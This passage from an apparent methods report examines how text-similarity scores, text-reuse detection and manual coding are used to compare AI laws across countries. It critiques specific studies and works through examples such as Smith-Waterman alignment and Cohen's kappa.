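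Exceptions are hard to capture partly because they are short. Adding five new words to a clause of 200 different words leaves the word-count similarity at 0.99, even if those five words exempt most of the industry. Averaging embeddings over a whole law dilutes an exception similarly. The scope of an exception can also be unclear to a careful reader. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had language models translate legal provisions into formal logic and looked for cases where the translations disagreed. Eight leading models, which can work through a sentence's grammar, split evenly over an exception in the EU AI Act's rule on biometric categorisation. The European Commission reads the same exception more broadly than some civil-society groups do. A single similarity score cannot show which reading is right.

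### The same pair, scored by different models

Albayrakoglu and Aydin used eight embedding models to compare the EU AI Act with edited encyclopedia entries on three theories of ethics, to find out which theory the Act most resembles. Their study is also a useful placebo test, because the encyclopedia entries impose no legal duties. The table shows how similar each entry is to the Act's provisions, excluding the preamble, for four of the models.

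| Model | Virtue ethics | Deontological ethics | Consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| SBERT | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DistilBERT | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GTE-base | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The entry on virtue ethics scored 0.24 or 0.93 depending on the model. Two models, GTE-base and E5-base, scored every comparison of an entry with the Act between 0.92 and 0.95, so a high score may mean only that a model gives high scores to everything. The ranking was much more stable, and all eight models ranked deontological ethics, the theory based on duties, first. Albayrakoglu and Aydin therefore compare rankings across models and never average the raw scores. Consequentialism always came second when they averaged whole documents, but virtue ethics ranked above it in six to eight of 16 cases when they compared sentences or short blocks.

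### Scores for 64 countries

The largest study to apply these methods to AI law, Silva's *Decoding Global AI Governance* (2024), covers 1,065 documents from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. The documents are laws, bills and national strategies in English, Spanish and Portuguese, collected from the OECD's database, national databases and news alerts. Silva converted them to vectors with tf-idf, Word2Vec and BERT and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. Similarity to the EU is 88% for Singapore, 87% for Canada and the African Union, 85% for China, Nigeria and Kenya, 81% for the United States and 74% for Australia. Silva concludes that AI rules in many regions align closely with the EU's and that this shows the EU's influence.

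The scores can't show influence. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the 87% score between the EU and the African Union is as much evidence that the African Union influenced the EU as the reverse. The published scores are also undated, so they don't show whether any pair has become more alike.

It is unclear whether the scores are high, because Silva doesn't report which of the three kinds of vector produced them or compare them with expert judgements or unrelated texts. With GTE-base, virtue ethics would score higher than Singapore. Silva may well have used a model with a wider range of scores, in which case 88% would mean more.

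Another possible explanation is averaging. Suppose every document scored 0.5 against every other, so that no two countries were really closer than any others. Two countries with one document each would score 0.5. Two countries with ten documents each would score 0.91 if the researcher averaged each country's ten lists (all of equal length) before comparing, because averaging cancels what is peculiar to each document and leaves what AI policy documents have in common. A country with ten documents and a country with one would score 0.67. If Silva's country scores come from averages like these, the EU would look similar to everyone because it has produced so many AI policy documents. The same thing happens within documents. In all 48 combinations of model, ethics entry and section of the Act that Albayrakoglu and Aydin tested, the score rose as they averaged over larger blocks of sentences.

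Most of Silva's documents are national strategies, which contain few binding rules. Silva also coded individual statements by strength and put only 3% of those in strategies in the strongest class, compared with 14% of those in hard law. Strategies are bound to look alike at this level of generality. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) coded the contents of 74 national strategies and found that 68 included the ethical use of AI among their principles. This finding is more informative than a similarity score because it identifies what the strategies share, but it still shows agreement only on a principle.

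Translation may add to the resemblance. The corpus contains only English, Spanish and Portuguese texts, so the scores for China, Japan and South Korea are based on versions written in or translated into one of those languages. A translator who borrowed the EU's terms would have raised the country's score.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a commentary from a transatlantic policy think tank, reaches a very different conclusion from reading the laws. It argues that the EU AI Act has inspired few imitators. It describes two Peruvian laws that echo the Act and finds that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Singapore, China, Nigeria and Kenya are not on that list, despite Silva's scores of 85% or more. Both findings could be correct if these governments discuss the same issues as the EU without adopting its duties. Silva's scores would then be evidence of a shared subject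 but little evidence of shared requirements.

### "Structured divergence"

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same documents. In the dissertation *No Fate But What We Make* (Salve Regina University), Schoch (2026) analysed 37 policy documents that the US, the EU, China and international organisations issued between 2016 and 2024. Schoch used topic models and semantic similarity to separate differences in vocabulary from differences in meaning. The vocabularies were distinct, with the US and the EU emphasising risk management, China leadership in innovation, and international organisations effects on society. Yet the documents increasingly shared underlying concepts, especially on AI safety, ethical principles and the need for standards. Schoch calls this combination "structured divergence" and infers that governments could coordinate more easily than their different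 vocabularies suggest.

That may be right, but the methods alone could produce much of this pattern. A word-based measure gives low scores to texts that use different words for the same thing, while an embedding measure gives high scores to almost any two texts on the same subject. The two measures might well show structured divergence between US, European and Chinese documents on cybersecurity or space policy too. Testing them on such documents would show how much of the result is specific to AI.

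The trend is more informative than the gap, because a constant bias can't explain a rise over time. But 37 documents across nine years and four groups of authors is only about one per group per year, so a single unusual document could move the trend. Schoch describes three phases: optimism about innovation in 2016–17, attention to social effects in 2018–19, and an emphasis on risk and the workforce from 2020. Over the same years, governments moved from writing strategies to writing laws, and generative AI became a new subject for all of them. Either change could make the documents' embeddings more similar without any agreement on duties.

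### A statute and four executive orders

*Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the EU and the US. It compared the EU AI Act with four executive orders on AI that President Trump issued in 2025, and found a "profound structural and conceptual divergence". The Act's characteristic words include "high-risk", "provider", "conformity" and "compliance", while those of the orders include "policy", "national", "promote" and "leadership". Nizza infers that the EU's regulatory philosophy is based on enforceable rules to prevent harm, and the US's on executive discretion and support for innovation.

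A simpler explanation is that Nizza compared different kinds of document. A statute that regulates companies has to define which ones it covers and what they must do, whereas an executive order mainly tells federal agencies what to do. The four orders also cover rather different subjects from the Act: removing barriers to American leadership in AI, keeping "woke AI" out of the federal government, exporting American AI technology and speeding up permits for data centres. An EU policy on data centres would presumably differ from the AI Act in many of the same ways.

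The choice of which executive orders to compare matters as much as the choice to compare orders rather than statutes. Nizza notes in a footnote that the Biden administration's order on AI, since repealed, contained commitments on accountability, bias and testing before deployment that broadly aligned with the EU Act. The same method, applied to the same country two years earlier, might therefore have produced a much milder conclusion. The comparison could also have used American AI statutes, such as California's law on frontier developers, passed in September 2025.

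A word's weight can easily mislead. "Shall", the usual word for a legal duty in English, has a tf-idf weight of 0.71 in the American orders and only 0.36 in the EU Act. Nizza sensibly attributes the difference to the president's instructions to agencies, rather than concluding that the orders impose more duties on companies. Boilerplate probably contributes too, since executive orders routinely end with phrases such as "This order shall be implemented consistent with applicable law".

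The tf-idf weighting has little effect here. "Shall" appears in both texts, so the formula given earlier would give it a weight of zero. But Nizza used scikit-learn, a software library whose default settings add 1 to the logarithm and smooth the counts. With only two documents, a word's frequency is multiplied by 1 if the word appears in both and by about 1.4 if it appears in only one. The results are therefore close to plain word frequencies, and tf-idf can't discount words that are common across a large collection, as it was designed to do.

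Nizza also trained a Word2Vec model on these few texts and plotted the words in three dimensions. Words found only in the EU Act formed a tight cluster, words found only in the orders were more scattered, and the two groups hardly overlapped. Some separation was inevitable, because Word2Vec positions a word based on the words that appear near it in the text, and a word found only in the EU Act appears only near other words from the Act. The model also included words that occur just once, and one occurrence is very little evidence about a word's meaning.

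Even within a single law, the kind of text affects the score. The EU AI Act opens with 180 recitals, which explain its purposes and make up about a third of its sentences. Albayrakoglu and Aydin found that the recitals were closer to every ethics entry than the binding provisions were, under every model and averaging method. Anyone who compares the Act with a law that has no long preamble should probably leave out the recitals, or at least report the score with and without them.

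### Texts in several languages

Multilingual embedding models can compare laws without translating them first. So far the most relevant tests concern other fields of law. In *Bridging National and International Legal Data*, Nakamura (2026) describes two experiments in matching provisions. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that the software finds, and has a maximum of 1. Matching Japan's electricity and gas statutes, which share a language and have similar structures, gave an F1 of 0.768. Matching the family law in the Japanese and German civil codes gave only 0.348. Nakamura attributes the drop to differences in language, translation and legal concepts.

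A newer prototype links articles of the Japanese civil code to Korean and French ones. Nakamura had to set a different cut-off for each country to get comparable numbers of matches, accepting Korean articles at a similarity of 0.95 or more and French articles at 0.80 or more. This suggests that Korean articles generally score higher, perhaps because the laws are more similar or perhaps because the languages are. A ranking of countries by how similar their AI laws are to the EU's could therefore partly reflect how similar their languages are to English.

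Further training may reduce the problem. Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained three multilingual models on 24,953 documents of EU environmental law in 25 languages. The models became better at finding the right legal text, especially in languages with little training data, and some of the improvement carried over to languages not in the training set. EU law can also be used to measure the effect of language. The AI Act exists in 24 official language versions with the same legal force, so a perfect measure of legal content would give any two of them the maximum score. If the Finnish and English versions score 0.88, a score of 0.88 between a law in Finnish and one in English could mean that they are legally identical.

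Researchers who read bills in their original language can find differences that an overall similarity score would hide. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America*, da Silva and Garcia classified 124 AI bills from ten countries and found that many contained criminal provisions and that protections for children and women predominated. The EU AI Act creates no criminal offences, but it would still share a good deal of vocabulary about AI systems and the harm they cause with a Latin American bill on deepfakes.

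### Checks that would make the scores credible

The most useful check is probably a placebo comparison. Before reporting that two AI laws have a similarity score of 0.87, a researcher could score each of them against a food safety act, a banking act and some official prose that isn't law. If those pairs score 0.85, 0.87 means very little. For a claim about change over time, the placebo comparison should cover the same period. If countries' food safety laws became more similar at the same rate as their AI laws, the cause may be a general change in drafting style or in the available translations.

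Boilerplate needs its own control because it can make laws with different duties look similar. Suppose two laws share 300 words of boilerplate, and each has another 200 words setting out its duties. They share no duties, the wording of those duties has no words in common, and neither law repeats a word. Their word-count similarity is 300/500, or 0.6, all of it from the boilerplate. Removing titles, definitions, commencement clauses and other boilerplate before scoring would reduce it to 0. Length also needs a control, because a 100-word law whose every word appears in a 1,000-word law scores only 0.32 if neither law repeats a word.

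A researcher can also edit a real law and see how the score changes. Adding "not" to its main duties, moving its deadlines or exempting most companies should lower the score a lot, while rewording the duties without changing their effect should hardly lower it. Cao's results suggest that many current models would fail the test of adding "not". That test takes very little effort to run, and a model that fails it can't support any claim that laws share duties.

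Expert judgements are slower but more direct. In *Legal Case Document Similarity* (2022), a study of court cases, three legal experts independently scored the similarity of 100 pairs of documents from 0 to 1. The same design could work for AI law. Experts could score pairs of provisions by whether they require the same actor to do the same thing, and the researcher could then check whether the software ranks the pairs in the same order. The sample should include pairs that the software rates as dissimilar as well as very similar, so that the researcher can find similarities the software misses.

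Experts also disagree, which limits how closely any software can match their judgments. In *Datasets for Portuguese Legal Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023), experts gave completely opposed labels to more than 20% of 100 document pairs, with one calling the documents similar and another dissimilar. Asking experts about a specific duty rather than "similarity" would probably reduce the disagreement. A high rank on a public benchmark does not replace this expert labelling. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) has ten expert-annotated test sets from six jurisdictions, but it tests whether a model can find a relevant text, and a relevant text may impose the opposite duty.

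Researchers should also run each comparison with several models and compare the rankings, as Albayrakoglu and Aydin did. If Singapore is closer to the EU than Australia is under all eight models, the finding isn't specific to one model. But it could still be an effect of document type or translation, which would influence all eight.

Comparing laws with a fixed description instead of with each other also helps. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policies against written rubrics for five objectives: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A score at least indicates which objective a text emphasises, and readers can inspect the rubric and object to it. The scores measure a policy's relevance to an objective, and Carvão and colleagues don't claim that they measure whether the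 policy would work.

### Finding passages worth reading

The case for these methods is much stronger if a person reads the results. Twenty jurisdictions with 200 AI provisions each would produce 7.6 million pairs of provisions from different jurisdictions, far too many for any team of lawyers to compare. If the researcher starts from 40 duties in one law and has the software retrieve the three closest passages from each of the other 19 jurisdictions, the lawyers have 2,280 passages to read, which takes a few weeks.

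Most of the failures above do little harm when the software matches individual clauses for someone to read. If it returns a prohibition alongside a duty, or a 2-day deadline alongside a 15-day one, the reader will notice and may want both. Matching clauses also avoids averaging a whole law into one list of numbers. Nakamura's prototype runs a quick embedding search, then a slower model that processes both provisions together, and keeps at most three matches per country for each Japanese article. Nakamura describes the results as candidates for experts to evaluate.

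*Navigating Global AI Regulation* applies the same idea to AI rules, with a search system built on 38,750 embedded passages. A search by meaning can rank reports about a law above the law itself, because a report may explain the subject in words closer to the user's question. The system therefore lets users filter searches by jurisdiction and type of document.

The more serious risk is that the software misses a passage, such as a duty in an old product safety law that shares few terms with the EU AI Act. Reading a random sample of the passages the software didn't select would show roughly how often this happens, and a local lawyer could check whether duties that appear to be missing really are.

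## Tracing copied and borrowed legal text

Text-reuse detection searches two documents for passages that are the same or nearly the same, much as plagiarism software does. A long match is good evidence that one drafter copied the other, or that both copied a third text. Two drafters working independently may both write "shall report", but they are very unlikely to write the same 30 words in the same order. Similarity scores for whole documents can't provide such evidence.

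### How software finds a copied passage

The software first splits each text into short overlapping sequences. The phrase "developer shall report a serious incident" contains two sequences of five words, one starting at "developer" and the other at "shall". Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy, who study investment treaties, use characters instead of words. In Opinio Juris' *Computational Analysis of International Law* (2016), they split "shall be permitted" into 14 five-character pieces, from "shall" to "itted". They then compare texts using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared pieces divided by the number of different pieces in the two texts combined. "Shall not be permitted" has 18 pieces and shares 11 of them with the original, so the score is 11/21, or 0.52. The extra word nearly halves the score of a phrase this short, but it would not visibly change the score of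 a whole treaty.

Scoring every pair of passages in a large collection would take too long, so the software next discards pairs with few sequences in common. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) compared the sections of every bill in the US Congress of 2009–10. The 119,704 distinct sections make 7.2 billion pairs. Keeping only pairs with at least five ten-word sequences in common reduced this to 1.6 million, which took a couple of hours to process.

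The last step finds and scores the best matching stretch in each remaining pair. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It adds points for each matching word and deducts points for mismatches and for gaps, where one text has a word with no counterpart in the other. Let $s(a_i,b_j)$ be the points for pairing word $i$ of the first text with word $j$ of the second, and let $g$ be the (negative) points for a gap. The software fills in a table of scores:

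$$M_{i,j}=\max\{0,\;M_{i-1,j-1}+s(a_i,b_j),\;M_{i-1,j}+g,\;M_{i,j-1}+g\}$$

Each entry is the score of the best matching stretch ending at those two words. The zero lets a stretch start anywhere, so different wording elsewhere in the two laws doesn't lower its score. The best stretch overall ends at the highest entry in the table, and the software traces back from there to find where it starts.

Suppose one law says "The developer shall report a serious incident within 15 days of discovery" and another says "Every large developer shall promptly report a serious incident within 2 days of discovery". A match adds 3 points, a mismatch subtracts 2 and a gap subtracts 3. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) uses these values in a study of US state bills.

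| First law | Second law | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| developer shall | developer shall | +6 | 6 |
| (gap) | promptly | −3 | 3 |
| report a serious incident within | report a serious incident within | +15 | 18 |
| 15 | 2 | −2 | 16 |
| days of discovery | days of discovery | +9 | 25 |

The stretch starts at "developer" because including the words before it would lower the score. If the second law said "shall not report" instead of "shall promptly report", the score would still be 25.

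Both studies of US bills penalized starting a gap more than extending one, because drafters often insert several words at once.

### Discounting boilerplate

Most matches between laws do not reflect a shared policy idea. Wilkerson and two other raters sorted 3,400 of the health-law matches described below and found a shared idea in only about 16%. They defined a policy idea as a specific grant of legal authority, such as a duty on employers. The largest group of matches was boilerplate, such as standard clauses that set up commissions or require reports. Wilkerson and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to remove boilerplate and accepted the remaining matches above a cut-off score. In tests, this procedure found 97% of the shared ideas, but 35% of the matches it accepted contained no shared idea. Most of these errors were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, so the team labelled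 another 2,000 matches before producing its results.

Linder and colleagues avoid hand labelling. They compare the vocabulary of each match $m$ with a random sample of 1,000 other matches $r_k$ and reduce its score $S$ accordingly:

$$S^{*}=S\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\cos(m,r_k)\right)$$

A match that scores 100 falls to 30 if its average similarity to the sample is 0.7, but only to 90 if the average is 0.1.

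This approach could hide convergence. If 60 jurisdictions copied the same incident-reporting clause, its wording would become common in the corpus and the formula would treat it more like boilerplate. Wilkerson's initial filter has the same weakness because it ignores ten-word sequences that occur more than 100 times. Researchers should read the most frequent passages before discarding them, because these may include the duties that have spread furthest.

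### Copying in bills and treaties

Text-reuse analysis has revealed a lot of borrowing that official records don't show. Wilkerson and colleagues found that 312 of the 432 substantive sections in the 2010 US health care law, known as Obamacare, matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Every Republican in Congress opposed the health care law, but Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills.

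The direction of borrowing was unusually clear in this case. The bill that became the law dealt with mortgages for military personnel until the Senate replaced its entire text, so the sponsors of earlier health bills can't have copied from it. But the text of most laws is public for months before they pass, so similar bills may have borrowed from it. Wilkerson and colleagues say that text reuse cannot establish causality, and that their own claims of influence also rest on assumptions and context.

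A state bill can copy text from another state's bill almost word for word. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool for state bills, matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill to a 2012 Louisiana bill. The matching sections differ mainly in misspellings and formatting, such as "16" for "sixteen".

Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They scored each bill against the 500 most similar ones, which produced 225 million matches with a median score of 18. They checked whether high scores indicate similar policies using lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs that scored well above 100 were nearly always on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored much lower. A high score is therefore a reliable sign of similar policy, but a low score is weak evidence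 that policies differ. The method was only slightly better than cosine similarity at identifying related bills (0.17 compared with 0.15, on a measure where guessing would score 0.06).

Treaties contain even more copied text. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 bilateral trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single earlier one, counting only runs of at least five identical words. Counting only whole identical sentences lowered the average overlap by 10%, so the finding doesn't depend much on the five-word threshold. According to the abstract of the later published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), copying is most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own treaties and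 among powerful states that want to spread their rules.

A copied mistake can identify the source of a text better than a similarity score can. For example, the annexes to Canada's 2008 trade agreement with Peru mistakenly list government bodies of Colombia, with which Canada was negotiating at about the same time.

### Model bills on AI

The best measured evidence of copying in AI law comes from the United States. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) was released by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University in January 2026. It compares 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that organisations write for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC),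 and one reportedly from Workday, a human resources software company.

The method is simpler than Smith-Waterman. Software splits each text into sentences, ignores sentences with fewer than ten words, and counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. A bill counts as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences have a match of 80% or more in the bill. Twelve bills met this test for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample.

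This figure does not estimate the total amount of copying in AI legislation, because Pham and colleagues searched for three known templates and did not report how much the 1,804 bills copied from each other. They also shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI-related keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average, so they may have missed copying elsewhere in those bills. Most of the bills are also proposals rather than laws.

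The clearest match is the AI Civil Rights Act, which a US senator introduced in September 2024. It follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but omits the model's whole title on data security. The model explicitly served as the bill's foundation, according to *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026).

The direction of borrowing is less certain for other bills. Four of the twelve bills that match the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, but the committee published the model only in December of that year, so the model's drafters may have borrowed from those bills. Three bills from 2023 also match the Workday template, which journalists made public in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the template influenced those bills, perhaps through private circulation, or the bills influenced the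 template.

### California, New York and Illinois

That sample ends before any of the three states passed its law on frontier developers, so the analysis does not measure their overlap. The view that these laws form a coordinated set comes from the GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary, which is based on a reading of the laws and does not report how much wording they share.

The political history supports his reading. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California enacted its law that September. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought New York's text closer to California's. When she signed the bill in December, her office described it as building on California's framework. This history is better evidence of diffusion than most text comparisons could provide, but it doesn't show how much of the text New York copied.

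A text-reuse study could find out by comparing successive versions of the New York bill with California's statute. Passages that match California's but appear only in New York's later version would be strong evidence that New York copied from California. Wilkerson and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for any law with a long public history. The comparison should also include SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because drafters in both states could have borrowed from it.

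### Do other countries copy the EU AI Act?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules beyond its borders. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide to avoid running separate systems, and foreign legislatures may copy EU law. Only the copying by legislatures should leave traces in other countries' statutes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is often cited as an example. Like the EU AI Act, it places extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. But it calls these systems "high-impact" rather than "high-risk", has no list of banned uses and devotes many provisions to promoting the industry. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

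Brazil's main AI bill, which its Senate approved in December 2024, is closer to the EU AI Act. It would ban some uses as an excessive risk and impose stricter duties on high-risk systems. Unlike the EU Act, it would also require developers to pay copyright holders for works used in training. The bill that Chile's government introduced in May 2024 sorts AI systems into four risk categories much like those commonly used to describe the EU Act. The CEPA commentary discussed earlier omitted Chile, naming only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.

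Of the later laws, the one Vietnam passed in December 2025 also classifies AI systems by risk, but into three levels, while Japan's 2025 law has no risk categories.

All of these comparisons rely on reading the texts, often in translation, and none measures copied text. They are decent evidence that the idea of regulating AI by risk has spread, and Brazil's and Chile's drafters certainly knew of the EU's work. The evidence for copied provisions is much weaker, because a government can borrow the idea of risk categories and write all of the duties itself.

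### The OECD definition and other shared sources

A foreign law may share a long passage with the EU AI Act because it took the words from another source. The OECD published a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023, partly so that governments would use the same one. The EU Act's definition shares 30 consecutive words with the revised version, including "for explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". If another country copied those words from the OECD, software would report a long match with the EU Act.

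Colorado's 2024 AI act defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". California's frontier AI law has a similar phrase. A researcher who compared only American and European texts might conclude that both states had copied the EU, though the OECD is at least as likely a source.

Small differences in wording can help show whether a law's drafters borrowed from the EU Act or the OECD's definition. The EU Act says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", while the OECD's version says that systems vary in their adaptiveness. If a law uses "may exhibit", its drafters probably borrowed from the EU. But the EU's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" doesn't identify the source, because it was already in the OECD's 2019 text. In English translation, South Korea's definition refers to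 a given goal and to "real and virtual environments", which resembles the 2019 OECD wording more than the EU's.

Researchers could compare each foreign law with the OECD definition first, remove whatever matches, and then compare the rest with the EU Act. They would also need the EU's drafts. Brazilian senators introduced their bill in May 2023, when the EU Act was still under negotiation, so anything they had copied from it by then must have come from a draft.

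Shared sources can also be much older than AI policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary describes the EU AI Act as following a standard template that product-safety lawyers know, and the "Great American AI Act" as classic US product-safety legislation. Both include a check before sale, define a product and the companies responsible for it, and require reports of serious incidents. If the commentary is right, the two texts may look alike because their drafters learned from similar traditions, rather than because one copied the other.

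### Small edits, rewording and translation

Two passages can match almost word for word and still differ in an important way. One example from Wilkerson and colleagues is a duty to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. An earlier Senate bill required employers to "make reasonable efforts" to provide the place, while the final health care law required them to provide it. Wilkerson and colleagues count the two passages as the same policy idea, which is fair for tracing where it came from. But the final law is stricter, because an employer who makes reasonable efforts and still fails to provide the place has broken it.

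Matching passages can also contain different numbers. Linder and colleagues show a New Jersey bill and a Georgia bill with almost identical rules on tax credits, except that New Jersey requires five equal instalments and Georgia four. The match scores 110. AI laws could similarly differ in a reporting deadline or compute threshold. The ACLU and Brown method would also miss such changes, since adding "not" to a sentence of 100 characters leaves its similarity above 95%. A researcher should therefore have the software display the differences within each match and have a lawyer read them.

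Independent drafting causes the opposite error, because two governments may write the same duty in different words and text-reuse detection will find no match. Rearranging a copied section can also break one long match into several short ones that fall below the cut-off. Journalists had linked a Connecticut AI bill to the Workday template, but the bill didn't reach Pham and colleagues' threshold. It might have borrowed less than the others, or its sponsor might have reworded more of the text.

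Translation removes most of the evidence of copying, because exact matching works only within a language. Researchers can search the Brazilian and Chilean bills for passages copied from the EU Act's official Portuguese and Spanish versions, but a drafter who worked from the English version would have translated the same sentence differently. The Act has no official Korean version, so a comparison with South Korea's law has to use an unofficial translation or multilingual embeddings. Embeddings can find passages on the same subject, but they can't show that one is a translation of the other. Researchers would need other evidence for that, such as committee reports that cite the EU Act or an odd phrase that makes sense only as a translation.

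### When borrowing leads to convergence

Widespread copying doesn't necessarily make laws more similar overall. Alschner and Skougarevskiy found that 81% of the investment chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, came from an earlier US treaty. But *Convergence and Divergence in the Investment Treaty Universe* (Alschner and Skougarevskiy, 2016), their wider study of 1,628 investment treaties, found increasing fragmentation among newer and more complex agreements. Governments borrowed clauses selectively and combined them in different ways. The older, simpler treaties were much more alike, and a single treaty with the 27 most common features could have replaced half the treaties in the study.

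The same could happen in AI law. In the earlier example, two laws had four duties each and shared two of them, giving a Jaccard index of 0.33. If one country then copied the other's two remaining duties word for word, and each added six new duties that the other lacked, the laws would share four duties out of 18 and the index would fall to 0.22. A text-reuse study would correctly find more copying, but the laws as a whole would have diverged.

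The amount of copied text doesn't show how much the copied parts matter. If two laws copy the OECD's definition of an AI system, they may cover similar systems, but the definition alone imposes no duties. A shared duty to report incidents would matter more, provided the same companies have to report the same events. The audit requirement found only in the Illinois frontier law is a real difference, even if the Illinois drafters copied everything else.

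## Coding laws duty by duty

Two laws can impose the same duty in different words, so comparing their wording will miss some of what they share. The most direct remedy is to have people read each law and record what it requires using a fixed set of categories. This is called coding, and the written rules for it are called a codebook. Researchers can then list Brazilian and Korean duties in the same table and count how many jurisdictions have each duty at each date. The quality of these counts depends on how good the categories are and how consistently the coders apply them.

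### From provision to data

Suppose a law contains this provision: "The provider of a frontier model shall report any serious incident to the Safety Authority within 15 days. A provider that fails to report is liable to a fine of up to €1 million." The table shows how a coder might record it using a simplified version of Schwab and colleagues' codebook.

| Question | Options | Code |
|---|---|---|
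| Who must act? | Provider, deployer, authority, supplier and others | Provider |
| What must they do? | One or more of four areas, including risk assessment and incident reporting | Incident reporting |
| What triggers the duty? | Exact words of the law | "any serious incident" |
| By when? | Exact words of the law | "within 15 days" |
| Towards whom? | Name of the body | Safety Authority |
| How firm is the wording? | Must, should, may, prohibit, report and others | Must, or report |
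| What force does the document have? | Hard law, soft law, strategy, non-binding | Hard law |
| What is the penalty? | Fine, loss of licence, corrective order and others | Fine |

Even this simple provision has an ambiguous row. A clause requiring a provider to report fits both "must" and "report", but the coder may choose only one. Without a rule for such cases, two coders could reasonably give different answers.

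The codebook also has to define where one provision ends and the next begins. Schwab and colleagues normally make one record per section of a law, so three duties produce one record if they share a section and three if each has its own. They warn that their counts show where a text is dense, not where its obligations are strong.

Some codes require research beyond the text. In this codebook, "should" counts as enforceable if the body that issued the document has enforcement powers, and as unenforceable otherwise. The same sentence can therefore get one code in a bank supervisor's guidance and another in a ministry's advice to the public. That seems sensible, but the coder has to know what powers each institution has.

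The choice of categories can make laws look similar before anyone starts coding. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* kept only elements that coders could assess "without excessive discretion" and that were present in all the laws it compared. The first rule makes the coding more reliable, but the second excludes any element found in only one law, so the taxonomy misses some of the largest differences. The resulting eleven measures, such as adoption status, sanctions and stakeholder consultation, describe how a law works more than what it requires of companies.

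### Cohen's kappa

To test consistency, two people code the same sample without conferring. The simplest statistic is the share of provisions on which they agree, but this flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Two coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

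$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 provisions binds the developer of a model. Both answer yes for 10 provisions and no for 80. Each also answers yes for five provisions where the other answers no. They agree on 90, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.90. Each answers yes 15% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61. The table compares this case with a more common duty and a rarer one.

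| Both yes | Both no | Coders differ | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

In the last row, the coders agree on 90% of provisions but found only two of the same duties, and each found five that the other didn't. Many duties in AI law are similarly rare, including the binding obligations on model developers that most readers want to know about.

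A high kappa doesn't prove that the coding is right, because two coders trained by the same person may share a misreading. Kappa also usually measures agreement only on the labels. If each coder first has to find the relevant provisions in a long statute, and they find different ones, a kappa computed on the provisions they both found excludes that disagreement.

A fall in coding errors can also look like convergence. Suppose two laws contain the same duties, and the coders get 10% of the yes-or-no answers wrong, at random. The coded data will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of items. If better-trained coders make only 5% errors when coding the laws for a later date, agreement rises to about 91% even though neither law has changed. The same team should therefore code the laws for both dates, preferably at the same time and in mixed order.

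### Lessons from shareholder protection

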